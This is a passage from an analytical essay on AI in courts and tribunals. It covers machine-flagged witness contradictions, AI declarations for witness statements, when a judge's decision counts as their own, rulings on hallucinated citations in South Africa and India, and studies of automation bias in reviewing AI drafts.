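The central objection to giving any decision-maker a list of weaknesses is that it will make them disbelieve the witness before the hearing starts. Suppose a judge first learns about Marsh that her card contradicts her statement. If she hesitates over the time, the judge may think she is being evasive, while someone who had read her statement first would think she was trying to remember. Her explanation that she followed a colleague back in may sound like an excuse. The list also omits supporting evidence, because a contradiction tool does not report claims that agree with the documents. Doubt can remain even after the judge dismisses the flag that caused it, much as an initial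 figure can influence later estimates.

Supporters can reply that judges already read the file and prepare questions, and that the law expects them to. In *AM (Sudan)* (2015), the Upper Tribunal held that a judge who has read everything beforehand may form views, provided that they stay provisional and the judge keeps an open mind. In an asylum appeal, the judge reads the Home Office's refusal letter, which may itself be a list of reasons for disbelieving the appellant. A witness is also better off facing a doubt at the hearing, when she can answer it, than discovering it in the decision.

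The reply is right that a judge may have doubts before the hearing. But everyone knows that a refusal letter is one side's argument, and the appellant has a copy, whereas a machine's list looks neutral and nobody can answer it if the judge keeps it private. Judges who find a conflict by reading the file also see the surrounding text, such as the opening words of Marsh's email, which a flag may omit. The objection is therefore strong against a private list of one side's weaknesses that the judge reads before the file, but much weaker against a list of conflicts in everyone's evidence that the judge opens after reading the statements.

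### Two-sided flags, disclosure and a chance to comment

The easiest remedy is to run the same search on both sides' evidence. The numbers of flags need not be equal. If one party has four witnesses and the other has one, matching the numbers would mean padding one list or cutting the other. The tool could also show whatever supports the witness beside each flag. Neither measure helps with errors that only the witness could spot.

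Disclosing the list to the parties before the hearing helps with those. Marsh could explain that she went out for a meal, and the employer could find the colleague who let her back in. There is a precedent in the asylum guidelines, under which a judge who notices a credibility problem that the refusal letter did not raise should point it out to the appellant's representative and ask them to deal with it.

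Disclosing machine-suggested questions in advance gives a dishonest witness time to prepare a story. That is a good reason to let advocates keep their own lists private, since surprise is a legitimate part of cross-examination, but a weaker reason for a judge to do so, since judges should not be setting traps. A more serious problem is that the judge's list may give one party's lawyer points that the lawyer had missed. In *WN*, the tribunal recognised both the need to warn a party about points that may count against them and the risk of appearing partisan by asking what nobody else thought to ask. It said that judges need not raise obvious points where credibility is already in dispute, but should generally raise important ones that are not obvious, or that an unrepresented person may have missed. By that standard, a tribunal would disclose the flags that could affect the result, after checking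 them, because a long unchecked list would be of little use to a frightened claimant.

Fairness requires at least a chance to comment at the hearing. In *KA v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2024), the Upper Tribunal set aside a decision partly because it relied on a submission that the claimant had no chance to answer. Advocates should also be able to ask more questions after the judge's, as they were in Hossain's case. A witness who needs a document from home may not be able to answer fully at the hearing, so the tribunal may have to accept the document afterwards. Nobody can comment on a flag that the judge never mentions but still remembers when deciding whom to believe. Only disclosing the flag solves this problem, so disclosure is worth the trouble when a case depends on credibility.

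### The Civil Justice Council's report on witness statements

Cross-examiners compare what witnesses say with what they said before, which works badly if software wrote the earlier account. Suppose Marsh gave a chatbot her draft statement and the card record and asked it to tidy the draft. It might change "about 9pm" to "during the evening", and the contradiction with the card record would disappear before anyone could ask about it.

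In its final report in October 2026, the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body for England and Wales, recommended that witnesses of fact declare that they did not prepare their statements with an AI tool that "generated or influenced" the substantive content, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). The declaration is meant to ensure that the evidence is in the witness's own words, which practice directions already require of trial statements, as the law firm CMS notes. Respondents to the Council's consultation had worried that AI might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence", Local Government Lawyer reported in *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*.

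The declaration would address the effect on the content rather than ban any particular tool, according to Carolino (2026) in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*. In *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*, lawyers told Law360 that they were unsure what counts as influence, since even routine preparation and research might qualify. The letter that YR translated with ChatGPT is a hard case because the software produced every English word, but the substance was still YR's if the translation was accurate.

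The Council recommended that experts declare when AI has generated or influenced the substance of a report, with enough detail for the other side to test it. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who co-chaired the working group, has urged experts to start disclosing this now and warned that those who do not may face searching cross-examination. In *Cornwall Council v M*, a 2026 family case, a social worker acting as an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot in parenting and carer assessments, and the judge could not give the evidence considerable weight (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

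The Civil Justice Council did not recommend a general declaration about AI for lawyers' written arguments, because lawyers are already responsible for the accuracy of those arguments. It also rejected a general requirement for lawyers to name the AI tools they have used, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. An advocate could therefore use software to find questions for a witness without telling anyone, while the witness would have to make a declaration about AI. This difference is defensible because the witness's words, unlike the advocate's questions, are evidence.

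The recommendations concern the civil courts, but tribunals have their own procedural rules. Until those rules change, a tribunal that wants to know how a witness prepared a statement can ask, as Judge Williams asked YR.

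## When a decision is the judge's own, and what follows when it may not be

Judges have long signed text that clerks and even the parties drafted, so a decision need not be in the judge's own words the way a witness's statement is supposed to be in the witness's. But the judge must make the decision. The relation that makes a decision the judge's own, even when someone else drafted it, is called attribution.

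Whether a decision is the judge's own is a separate question from who wrote the order, whether it is right, and who is legally responsible for it. Suppose a judge signs 30 machine-drafted orders without reading them, and all 30 happen to be right. The judge is legally responsible for the orders but did not make the decisions in them. Now suppose a judge reads both sides' papers, decides to refuse an extension of time, explains why to a clerk, and signs the clerk's draft after checking it. That decision is the judge's own, even though the clerk wrote the order and even if an appeal court later finds the decision wrong.

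Under the proposal for machine drafting, a judge who signs a draft is answerable for every line. That gives the judge a good reason to read the draft carefully, but it does not show that the judge did so.

### Drafts by assistants and parties

Courts worked out most of the law on this long before language models. In 1999, Milo, now a partner in a South African law firm, was a trainee helping Peter Reynolds arbitrate a complex commercial dispute. Reynolds told him what he thought of the case and how to write the award. Milo wrote a first draft, which Reynolds restructured and changed in substance. The losing company learned of Milo's role from Reynolds's detailed bill and went to court, arguing that Reynolds had delegated the decision to his clerk.

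The case reached the country's Supreme Court of Appeal, which found no misconduct in *Total Support Management v Diversified Health Systems* (2002). The parties had agreed that Reynolds would have an assistant for substantive work, which could include writing a first draft under his direction. But an assistant could never take over the decision, and the test was whether the arbitrator "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

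The parties had consented to Reynolds having help, and he had formed his views before the drafting began. Both points were in his favour, and they may not hold for a judge with a machine draft.

A draft by one of the parties is more suspect than an assistant's, because the party wants to win. In the US Supreme Court case *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a woman said a city had refused to make her its recreation director because of her sex. The trial judge issued a brief memorandum in her favour and then adopted findings her side had proposed. According to LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015), the appeal court thought this way of preparing the opinion justified close scrutiny, and it had often condemned judges who announced a result and left the winner to write the findings.

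The Supreme Court took a more lenient view, and appeal courts may reverse adopted findings only if they are clearly wrong. In *SEC v Rogers*, a 1986 case excerpted in Alexi's *Can a judge reverse a finding made by the successful litigant*, another appeal court applied that rule to findings that the winner had drafted and a "very able" trial judge had corrected. But it noted that the judge made the corrections almost three years after hearing the case. By then a judge may remember too little of the evidence to notice what a draft has left out.

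The Canadian case went further, because the judge hid how much he had copied. A woman's uterus ruptured during a high-risk birth, and her son suffered permanent brain damage. The trial judge found three doctors, a nurse and the hospital liable for about $4 million. He copied 321 of his judgment's 368 paragraphs from the family's written arguments without acknowledgment. The provincial appeal court ordered a new trial because it was not satisfied that he had reached his own conclusions.

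In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada reversed that ruling. Courts presume that a judge is impartial, and copying rebuts the presumption only if it would convince a reasonable, well-informed observer that the judge never thought independently about the case. York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) explains that the court relied on signs of independent thought. The judge had written some original paragraphs, rejected some of the family's arguments, and awarded a different sum from the one they asked for.

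The Supreme Court held that the decision was the judge's own, but then found most of it wrong. It dismissed the claims against four of the five defendants and upheld only the finding that one doctor had failed to obtain the mother's informed consent. Errors can also bear on whether a decision is the judge's own. The law firm Bennett Jones points out in *SCC Greenlights Judicial Borrowing* that serious errors in copied text may suggest the judge never thought about it.

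England's Court of Appeal reached a similar result that year in *IG Markets v Crinion*, where the judge had taken nearly all of his judgment word for word from one barrister's closing submissions. The court called this "thoroughly bad practice" but upheld the judgment, with some hesitation, because a careful reading showed that the judge had evaluated the main issues.

In *Medpro v HMRC* (2025), the Upper Tribunal applied these principles to a tribunal's decision. Medpro Healthcare and Kalvinder Ruprai wanted to appeal late against tax penalties of more than £1 million, partly because Ruprai had been ill. The First-tier Tribunal refused in a 122-paragraph decision. It had taken almost all of the first 109 paragraphs from the two sides' written arguments without acknowledgment, though one of the few original paragraphs thanked the barristers for their "helpful summaries".

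On each point, the judge copied the argument of whichever side won, HMRC or the taxpayers, and left out the other side's. The decision barely mentioned the oral evidence, because the barristers wrote their arguments before the hearing and could not have included it. The judge also deleted HMRC's footnotes, so a passage from an Upper Tribunal ruling appeared as a quotation from the Court of Appeal.

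The Upper Tribunal allowed the appeal because the reasons were inadequate. For example, the judge had mentioned Ruprai's sick notes but had not explained what weight they carried. The taxpayers had not argued as a separate ground that the judge surrendered the decision to the barristers, so the copying mattered only as context. But the Upper Tribunal said that judges may use technology, including cut and paste, as long as it is clear "from a fair reading of the decision" that they brought their own independent judgment to the issues. That principle now governs machine drafts too, and Judge McNall applied it to his own use of AI in the Evans case.

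HMRC appealed on a different point, the Upper Tribunal's power to guide how tribunals treat late appeals (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *HM Revenue & Customs (appellant) v Medpro Healthcare Ltd & ors (respondents)*, 2025). According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), HMRC won in January 2026 and the case went back for a new hearing.

### Applying the test to a machine draft

These cases suggest that a decision is the judge's own if the judge understood what each side argued on the issues that could change the result, reached a conclusion on those issues, and adopted the written reasons because they explain that conclusion. Under this test, the judge does not have to come up with every argument and may copy any amount of text.

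How much a judge must do to make a decision their own depends on the order. A consent order may need only a brief check of its terms, but a finding that a witness lied requires the judge to have weighed the evidence.

A decision is more likely to be the judge's own if the judge makes it before AI drafts the ruling, as Reynolds did and as the Texas judge Xavier Rodriguez does. The person who reviews the American Arbitration Association's AI awards sees a proposed result first, but can still make the award their own by going back to the evidence and being willing to reject the draft. An appeal judge similarly reads the lower court's ruling before forming a view.

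CGTN's account of Judge Zhao Yating's case in Kunshan doesn't show whether the decision was Zhao's own. Zhao held a hearing before generating the draft. If Zhao had already decided whether the management company met its duty, and the draft agreed, the decision was Zhao's. If Zhao reached a view only because the draft was convincing, the decision was Zhao's only if Zhao then tested the draft against the evidence.

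An outsider usually can't tell from the text whether a decision is the judge's own. In Cojocaru, the signs of independent thought were original paragraphs, rejected arguments and a different sum of money. A language model can produce all of these in a few seconds, along with a sentence stating that the judge has carefully considered the losing side's submissions. These signs are therefore weaker evidence than they were when a person had to think to write them.

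When a judge copies from the parties, they can recognise their own words. Both sides did so in Medpro, and they produced an agreed copy of the decision with the borrowed passages marked. With a machine draft, the parties have no original to compare, because only the judge has the prompt and the output. A fair reading can still show that a decision ignores the main issue, as the Medpro decision largely did, but a decision that addresses the issue may still not be the judge's own.

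### Whether a clerk's draft is different

Whether a decision is the judge's own does not depend on whether a clerk or a machine drafted it. Neither holds judicial office, so neither may decide the case. A judge can adopt either kind of draft after proper thought or sign it without any.

How safely a judge can rely on a draft depends partly on whether a clerk or a model wrote it. A judge can ask a clerk why a paragraph is there, and the clerk may admit to being unsure whether a case applied. A model will also answer, but its answer is newly generated text that may not describe how it produced the paragraph. The model may also give in too easily when the judge objects, as Suttle and Lillis's trials suggest.

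A clerk's mistakes also tend to be easier to spot. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* argues that a model's inventions look like law, so the judge's ordinary way of reviewing a draft no longer works. The Polish examiners had a similar experience with GPT-4.1's exam paper.

Scale also matters, because a clerk who tends to favour landlords affects one judge's cases, while a similar tendency in the drafting tool of Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça could affect a large share of that court's work. Judges who hear appeals may be less likely to notice the tendency if they use the same model.

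Nobody outside chambers knows how much a clerk contributed or what the judge told the clerk. With a machine, a court could save every prompt and every draft, which would make it easier to show that the judge had decided before the machine wrote the order. So the test should be the same for clerks and machines, but a judge who uses a machine should keep better evidence of having met it.

### The argument for a right to a human judge

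Some lawyers argue that the parties have a right to a human judge, which would make attribution a constitutional matter. Webber Wentzel, a South African law firm, derives the right from that country's constitution. Its argument has roughly four steps, and each is open to objection:

1. *Everyone has the right to have a court, or another independent and impartial tribunal or forum, decide their legal disputes.* Section 34 of the constitution guarantees this. But the section does not mention humans, so a legislature might create an automated forum and maintain that it was independent and impartial.
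2. *Only a person can hold judicial office.* The constitution provides for the appointment of a fit and proper "woman or man", who must swear an oath. But that settles who may be a judge, not how much help a judge may have. A person who signs a machine's decision has still taken the oath. Other countries' tribunals also depend on statutes, which a legislature can change.
3. *The person who holds the office must consider the case.* South Africa's Constitutional Court has held that proper consideration is part of a fair hearing. But in that case, a court had failed to consider some material at all. Nobody complained that someone else had considered it for the judge. Supporters can reply that if anyone's consideration were enough, Reynolds could have let Milo decide.
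4. *If a machine produces the reasoning, the judge has not considered the case.* This is the weakest step, since a judge can study someone else's reasoning and agree with it. Webber Wentzel limits the claim to judges who rely on the machine so heavily that the consideration happened outside "a judicial mind".

With that limit, the argument is sound for South Africa, but it is narrower than its name suggests, because it rules out signing a machine's decision without considering the case but still lets judges use machine drafts. It also does not explain why a losing party should care whether the judge considered the case, especially if the machine applies the law more consistently than human judges, as GPT-5 did in Posner and Saran's car accident experiment. An objection based only on machines' mistakes becomes weaker as machines make fewer mistakes.

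A better reason is that a judge who has to justify a decision may change it. The Constitutional Court has called giving reasons "a discipline which curbs arbitrary judicial decisions". A judge who starts to write that a claimant's excuse is inadequate, but can't explain why, can grant the extension instead. If a machine supplies both the result and a fluent justification, the judge never has to attempt that explanation. The judge is also accountable only for failing to check the decision, not for making it.

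If people have a right to a human decision, they might be able to waive it. Milo thinks that parties to an arbitration can agree to a larger role for AI, provided their consent is informed, because arbitration already depends on consent. Consent is a weaker justification in a tribunal, because a benefits claimant offered a machine's decision this week or a human's in a year may feel that she has no real choice.

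The right would also be hard to enforce. South African judges' deliberations are confidential, and a litigant needs cogent evidence to rebut the presumption that a judge has kept the oath. Guidance in England and Wales does not generally oblige judges to describe their preparatory work, and under New Zealand's guidance they need not disclose that they used a chatbot. However, guidelines that a Council of Europe body adopted in December 2025 give parties a right to know which parts of a decision AI assisted. Webber Wentzel found no binding rule anywhere that requires disclosure, although South Africa's draft AI policy would reportedly introduce one. Until such a rule exists, a litigant who suspects that AI decided the case may have no evidence except errors in the decision.

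### FJL v TGO

That was the father's position in the High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026). When he and the mother divorced in 2019, he agreed to pay for their two children's private schooling. In November 2025 he asked the High Court to let him move them to a cheaper school. An acting judge (a lawyer who sits temporarily) ordered that the children stay at their school. The father wanted to appeal, which would normally have suspended the order. In March 2026 the acting judge refused him permission and directed that the order remain in force while he pursued the appeal in a higher court. The father challenged that direction before three High Court judges.

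Shortly before the hearing, his lawyers filed a note listing 11 errors in the acting judge's March judgment. The mother's lawyers agreed that the list was accurate, as did the senior librarian of the Johannesburg advocates' society and a court researcher. The table in the appeal judgment has 12 entries, which fall into three groups:

| Error | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real case, wrong reference | 8 | The reference for *Tyte Security Services* belongs to *Masako v Masako* |
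| Real case, wrong quotation or source | 3 | A passage credited to *Ntlemeza v Helen Suzman Foundation* comes from other cases |
| No such case | 1 | *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, cited in five paragraphs |

A careless person could have made many of these errors without any software. Two of the wrong references confuse the same pair of judgments, both called *Knoop v Gupta*, and another had the correct reference in its footnote. The Lubbe case is much harder to explain as a slip. The acting judge also recorded that the mother's junior barrister, Ms Mitchell, had supplied some of the faulty references, but both sides told the appeal court that she had not.

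Two of the three judges, Wright and Mahosi, declined to discuss AI. Wright wrote that the order was correct and that he did not find it necessary to "enter the lists about AI". In his view, taking the children out of school mid-year would harm them, and the father was wealthy enough to pay. The father's own barrister had accepted that the errors did not make the acting judge's order a nullity (an order with no legal effect).

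The third judge, Ingrid Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote separately, largely about the errors. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the Lubbe case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. Nobody had heard his side, and she considered it improper to ask him in chambers, out of the parties' sight. She wrote that he should explain himself to a professional body instead.

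Opperman nevertheless proposed limits on judges' use of AI. It may summarise, help with research, edit and support drafting, provided that the judge verifies the output and remains responsible. It may not be the decision-maker or the "verifier of last instance". Even the best checker in Liu and colleagues' tests missed some errors, and a judge who relied on such a tool to detect invented cases, without looking up the cases, would be using it as the last verifier.

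Opperman wrote that she would have found a breach of the father's right to a hearing before a court if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine". Webber Wentzel believes this is the first such statement by a South African judge. The statement does not bind other courts, because the case did not depend on it.

Opperman found no reported case in the UK, Canada, Australia or the United States in which a judge had expressly left the reasoning or the result to generative AI. The US judges Henry Wingate and Julien Neals issued rulings with false citations, but these are not clear exceptions because the citations do not show that AI determined the result.

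She then decided afresh, on the real law, whether the order should stay in force, and confirmed it. The father had stopped paying the fees in March 2025, and the school had ended the children's enrolment that October. At the school he preferred, the children would have had lessons in Afrikaans, a language they had never been taught in. The boy would have had to change schools twice in two years.

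Opperman considered the errors enough to require the acting judge to answer a charge of professional misconduct, and sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers. She chose the Council over the body that deals with complaints about judges because an acting judge remains a registered lawyer, so the Council can act even after the appointment ends. Courts usually deal with a poor acting judge by not appointing them again, which leaves no finding on the public record. She stressed that her remarks were observations for the Council to investigate, not findings.

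### Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank

Four weeks earlier, the Supreme Court of India had taken a much stricter position in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). The case concerned a company that had guaranteed another company's loans. When the borrower defaulted, the bank asked the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai to start insolvency proceedings against the guarantor. A suspended director argued that the guarantee had lapsed, partly because a corporate reorganisation had moved the company's liabilities elsewhere. The tribunal ruled for the bank in August 2024, and an appellate tribunal upheld the decision in September 2025.

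The Supreme Court checked six authorities the first tribunal had relied on. Three did not exist. The other three references led to real judgments, one under a different name, but those judgments did not contain the paragraphs the tribunal had quoted. The bank swore that its lawyers had not cited any of the six and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The appellate tribunal had repeated the whole list without noticing anything wrong.

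The court held that a decision based on invented material is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the material affected the result. An appeal court must set such a decision aside even if only "an iota" of invented material entered the decision-making. The judges compared invented precedents to methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984. They set aside both tribunals' decisions without considering who should have won, and told the first tribunal to decide the case again, preferably within two weeks. Until then, neither side could change its position.

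The same two judges had already dealt with a trial court that relied on apparently AI-generated judgments. They said this might amount to misconduct and not just an error of law, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing "AI-Generated Fake Judgments", Terms It Misconduct* (2026). In the Singh case, they said they did not object to the proper use of AI.

### Which rule is better

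The Indian rule is simple and gives judges a strong reason to check their citations. The losing party does not have to prove how an invented case got into the decision or what difference it made, which would often be impossible. The rule also keeps an appeal court from inventing better reasons than the judge had. In Medpro, the Upper Tribunal warned that the line between finding a judge's reasons in the wider context and unconsciously remaking the decision is extremely fine.

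But the rule harms parties who did nothing wrong. The bank in the Singh case was one, and it had to start again after nearly two years. In *FJL v TGO*, the same rule would have required the court to set aside the direction that kept the children in their school, because of a false citation that neither parent had supplied. A party with money could also hire someone to search every judgment against it for one bad reference.

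The law does not treat other errors this way either. Opperman thought her two colleagues' reading of "exceptional circumstances" conflicted with a higher court's ruling. If she was right, they made a legal error on the main issue in the case, yet nobody would say they had made no decision. It is hard to see why a false citation on a side issue should have a more drastic effect than a mistake about the governing law.

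Calling a decision "no decision" also creates confusion, because people act on court orders at once, for example by enrolling a child or freezing a company's assets. If an order with an invented citation never had legal effect, they cannot know whether to obey it until someone has checked every citation. The Indian court avoided some of this confusion by formally setting the decisions aside and keeping the parties' positions unchanged, an approach that treats such decisions as binding until a court intervenes.

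The Indian rule's most serious weakness is that it depends on whether the citations are real, rather than on whether the judge decided the case. If a judge decides a case with great care and then lets a clerk or a chatbot add supporting citations, one of which is false, the decision is still the judge's own, but it would fall under the rule. The rule would not cover a machine's decision that a judge signed unread, as long as every citation in it was real, even though nobody judged the case.

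A Canadian court may have drawn a similar inference too quickly. Milo mentions reports that the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award in 2026 on the ground that hallucinated authorities showed the arbitrator had in effect delegated the decision to AI. Invented cases are some evidence of delegation. They are stronger evidence when every authority cited is faulty, as in Mumbai, since a judge who had thought about the law would probably have opened at least one. A single false reference in a long and otherwise careful decision is very weak evidence.

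The approach in *FJL v TGO* is better, though it needs to be stricter. Wright upheld the order without explaining whether the false authorities had mattered, which gives a losing party little reassurance. Opperman's method of setting the false law aside and deciding again on the real law answers the father's complaint directly. It worked because all the evidence was on paper. If the acting judge had needed to decide which parent was lying, three appeal judges who never saw the parents testify could not safely have decided that for him.

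A sensible rule would presume that an invented authority on an important point makes the decision unsafe, and require the winning side to show that the result stands without it. If the winner can't, the appeal court should decide the case itself where the documents are enough, and order a new hearing where the result depends on witnesses. If there is good evidence that the judge never considered the case, the court should set the decision aside even if it looks correct. The judge's conduct is a separate matter for a disciplinary body.

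This rule might have led to the same result in the Singh case. The appellate tribunal had relied on a clause that kept the guarantee in force after a merger. The Supreme Court could have considered whether that clause was enough for the bank to win. If it was not, a new hearing was the right remedy, because none of the six authorities supported the points the tribunal had cited them for.

A court can pause proceedings that have not yet reached a final decision. Opperman mentions *Molawa v Matjhabeng Local Municipality*, in which the official chairing a disciplinary hearing had cited cases that did not exist. South Africa's Labour Court halted the hearing until a court could review the official's rulings.

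All of these remedies depend on someone discovering that the decision may not be the judge's own. In both Johannesburg and Mumbai, false citations exposed the problem, but better models with access to legal databases will produce fewer of them. A party who receives a polished decision with accurate citations will then have no way to tell whether the judge weighed the case or just signed the draft, unless the court keeps a record of how the judge reached it.

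## How well people catch errors in machine drafts

Under the proposal for machine drafting, a judge has to catch the software's mistakes before they take effect. But in October 2026 the Norwegian bar association warned that using AI in judging could affect judges' assessments through automation bias (Gräsberg, 2026, *Norska advokatsamfundet om AI*).

The catch rate is the share of the errors in a draft that a reviewer finds. Suppose software drafts 1,000 orders and 50 of them contain one serious error each. The number of wrong orders that go out is

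50 × (1 − catch rate)

- With a catch rate of 80 percent: 50 × 0.20 = 10
- With a catch rate of 50 percent: 50 × 0.50 = 25

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as they would their own work. Anchoring is the pull of a first draft or figure on the reader's judgment.

Automation bias lets an error through when a reviewer relies on the draft instead of checking it. For example, a draft gives the wrong date for an appeal, and the judge misses it because she doesn't open the file. Anchoring pulls the reviewer's own decision towards the draft. Suppose a judge would have awarded costs of £2,000, but first reads a draft that proposes £6,000. He checks it against the file, decides that £6,000 is too much, and awards £4,500, more than double what he would have awarded without the draft. More careful checking would catch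 the wrong date, but it might not correct the costs award.

Professional judges are susceptible to anchoring. In experiments, they awarded more compensation when they knew of a legal cap on damages, and it also influenced them when a claimant mentioned an award from a television court show. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) lists several such experiments, along with evidence of anchoring in real court records.

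An experiment in Spain shows that wrong advice can do harm even when few people accept it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 members of the public to judge three criminal cases. Each case came with seven witness statements that all pointed the same way, and a supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. In the third case, the rating contradicted the witnesses. One group saw the rating before giving their verdict, and the other saw it afterwards.

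In the third case, 66 percent of participants who had not yet seen the wrong rating gave the right verdict, compared with 37 percent of those who had seen it. Yet only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating. Of the 76 who saw the rating first and then had to confirm or change it, 15 kept it and 26 changed it to the right answer. The other 35 must have chosen "medium", the only option left, which looks more like anchoring than blind acceptance.

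Deciding before seeing the AI's rating did not protect the final decision from the AI's error. When the second group saw the wrong rating, the share with the right answer fell from 66 to 43 percent, which was not significantly better than the first group's 34 percent. A larger experiment with 260 people and nine cases had a similar result. Only about 30 percent of each group got all three misleading cases right when they could see the AI's rating.

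This is a warning for judges who rely on making up their minds before they look at AI output. But the evidence is mixed. Agudo and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they answered both before and after seeing the algorithm's answer. The participants in Spain were also not judges and did not have to write reasons.

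The Texas judge Xavier Rodriguez sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided the case. He does his own preparation and calls the tool "just an extra set of eyes", Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reported. A draft that follows his instructions may make a wrong decision look better supported than it is, though it will not pull him towards another result.

### Law students checking default judgments

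A court can issue a default judgment for the claimant when the defendant has not responded. Many of these judgments concern old consumer debts that a company has bought from the original lender. The court still has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements, such as proof that the company owns the debt.

Human reviewers working without AI miss many defects. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted default judgment. They found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10 percent should have ended in a smaller award, and 32 percent needed corrections before judgment. The court had rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. Court staff spend an average of four minutes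 on a case and have more than a dozen requirements to check.

The researchers built an assistant that uses GPT-4.1 to check each requirement. It extracts relevant quotations and tables from the file and discards any it cannot find in the original. It then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the passages.

In one test, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Both groups had the same checklist.

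| Type of defect | Defects in the test | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should have prevented judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% |
| Should have reduced the award | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Needed correcting first | 44 | 86% | 89% |

The students with AI were also about a quarter faster per requirement, and they wrongly found a judgment-preventing defect in 9 percent of valid cases, compared with 18 percent for the students without AI. But the numbers of defects are small. The rise from 73 to 82 percent means catching nine defects out of 11 instead of eight.

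Students with AI corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but some accepted wrong recommendations on points that students without AI got right. On six of the seven requirements, students with AI were more accurate than the AI alone. Worledge and colleagues designed the links to encourage such corrections. They cite earlier research in which prose explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice, while explanations that helped them check the evidence made them less likely to.

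That distinction matters for machine drafting because a tribunal's reasons are an explanation in prose, so a draft without links to the file would be closer to the kind of explanation that increased errors. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, also found that directing readers to the original text helped. They gave 206 law students either AI summaries of legal complaints or AI highlighting within the complaints. Highlighting cut the students' time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

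The default judgment study is encouraging for basic orders, but the assistant showed the student one question at a time, each requiring an answer, and did not write a decision. A judge reading a finished draft has to work out which questions to ask.

### Doctors and judges who receive drafts

Doctors who receive finished drafts have done much worse. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*

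Only 5 to 7 of the 20 doctors (25 to 35 percent) dealt adequately with each error. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, doctors sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unchanged, and 75 percent of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reported that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error.

The task resembles reviewing a draft order, because the doctor receives complete, fluent text and only has to approve it. But 20 doctors is a small sample, the patients were fictitious, and a judge may take more care over a public decision than a doctor takes over a message.

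Other medical reviewers have done far better. *For the record*, a review of research on machine-written clinical notes, describes a case in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Speech recognition often produces a wrong word that makes no sense in context, which is probably easier to notice than a plausible but false sentence from a language model.

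The largest trial with judges, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. One group received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received the assistant and only a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the course. A classifier later identified more AI-generated text in the opinions of judges who had the assistant. Their opinions also scored slightly better for quality, and appeals fell slightly in districts with more of these judges.

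The appeals and quality scores are some evidence against a collapse in standards, but appeals are a poor measure of how many errors judges catch, because a party has to notice an error and afford an appeal. The quality scores came from a language model that experts had validated, but a model that scores the text of an opinion cannot detect whether the judge left out an argument. The judges also used the assistant mainly for legal research and help with writing, and those with special training used it less for open-ended legal questions, where errors are harder to check.

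### Field trials of risk scores

Researchers have studied judges' use of algorithmic advice for longer in bail decisions. The Public Safety Assessment, which some US courts use, scores a defendant on nine factors to predict whether they will miss court or commit another crime if released. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020) reports the first field trial, in which a judge received the scores and a recommendation only in randomly selected cases.

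Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the trial covered 1,891 cases. When the judge received a recommendation, the decision matched it 70 percent of the time. But decisions made with the scores were no more or less accurate than those made without them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the trial, found that replacing the judge with the scores or a language model would have produced worse decisions about cash bail. The researchers have since run another trial of the same assessment in Utah, and *Triage Score* (2026) uses that trial to look for ways to improve the assessment.

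A judge and an algorithm may reach the same conclusion from the same criminal record, so a match between them does not prove that the judge deferred to the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available studies do not suggest over-reliance. They also cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which the algorithm's recommendations became less influential over time.

Agudo and colleagues note that officials in Catalonia disagree only 3.2 percent of the time with RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, although only 18 percent of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures suggest strong automation bias but do not prove it, because most of the agreement may concern low-risk prisoners, about whom the system could be right.

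The reassuring results on risk scores apply only partly to drafts. A judge can reject a score without any extra writing, but rejecting a draft may mean writing a new decision. A draft also makes a persuasive argument, which a score does not. And many judges have firm views about bail, so they may distrust a formula more than a document that looks like their own work. The trials show that judges do not automatically follow a machine, but are weaker evidence that a judge would notice one false sentence in an otherwise accurate draft.

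### Errors that need the file

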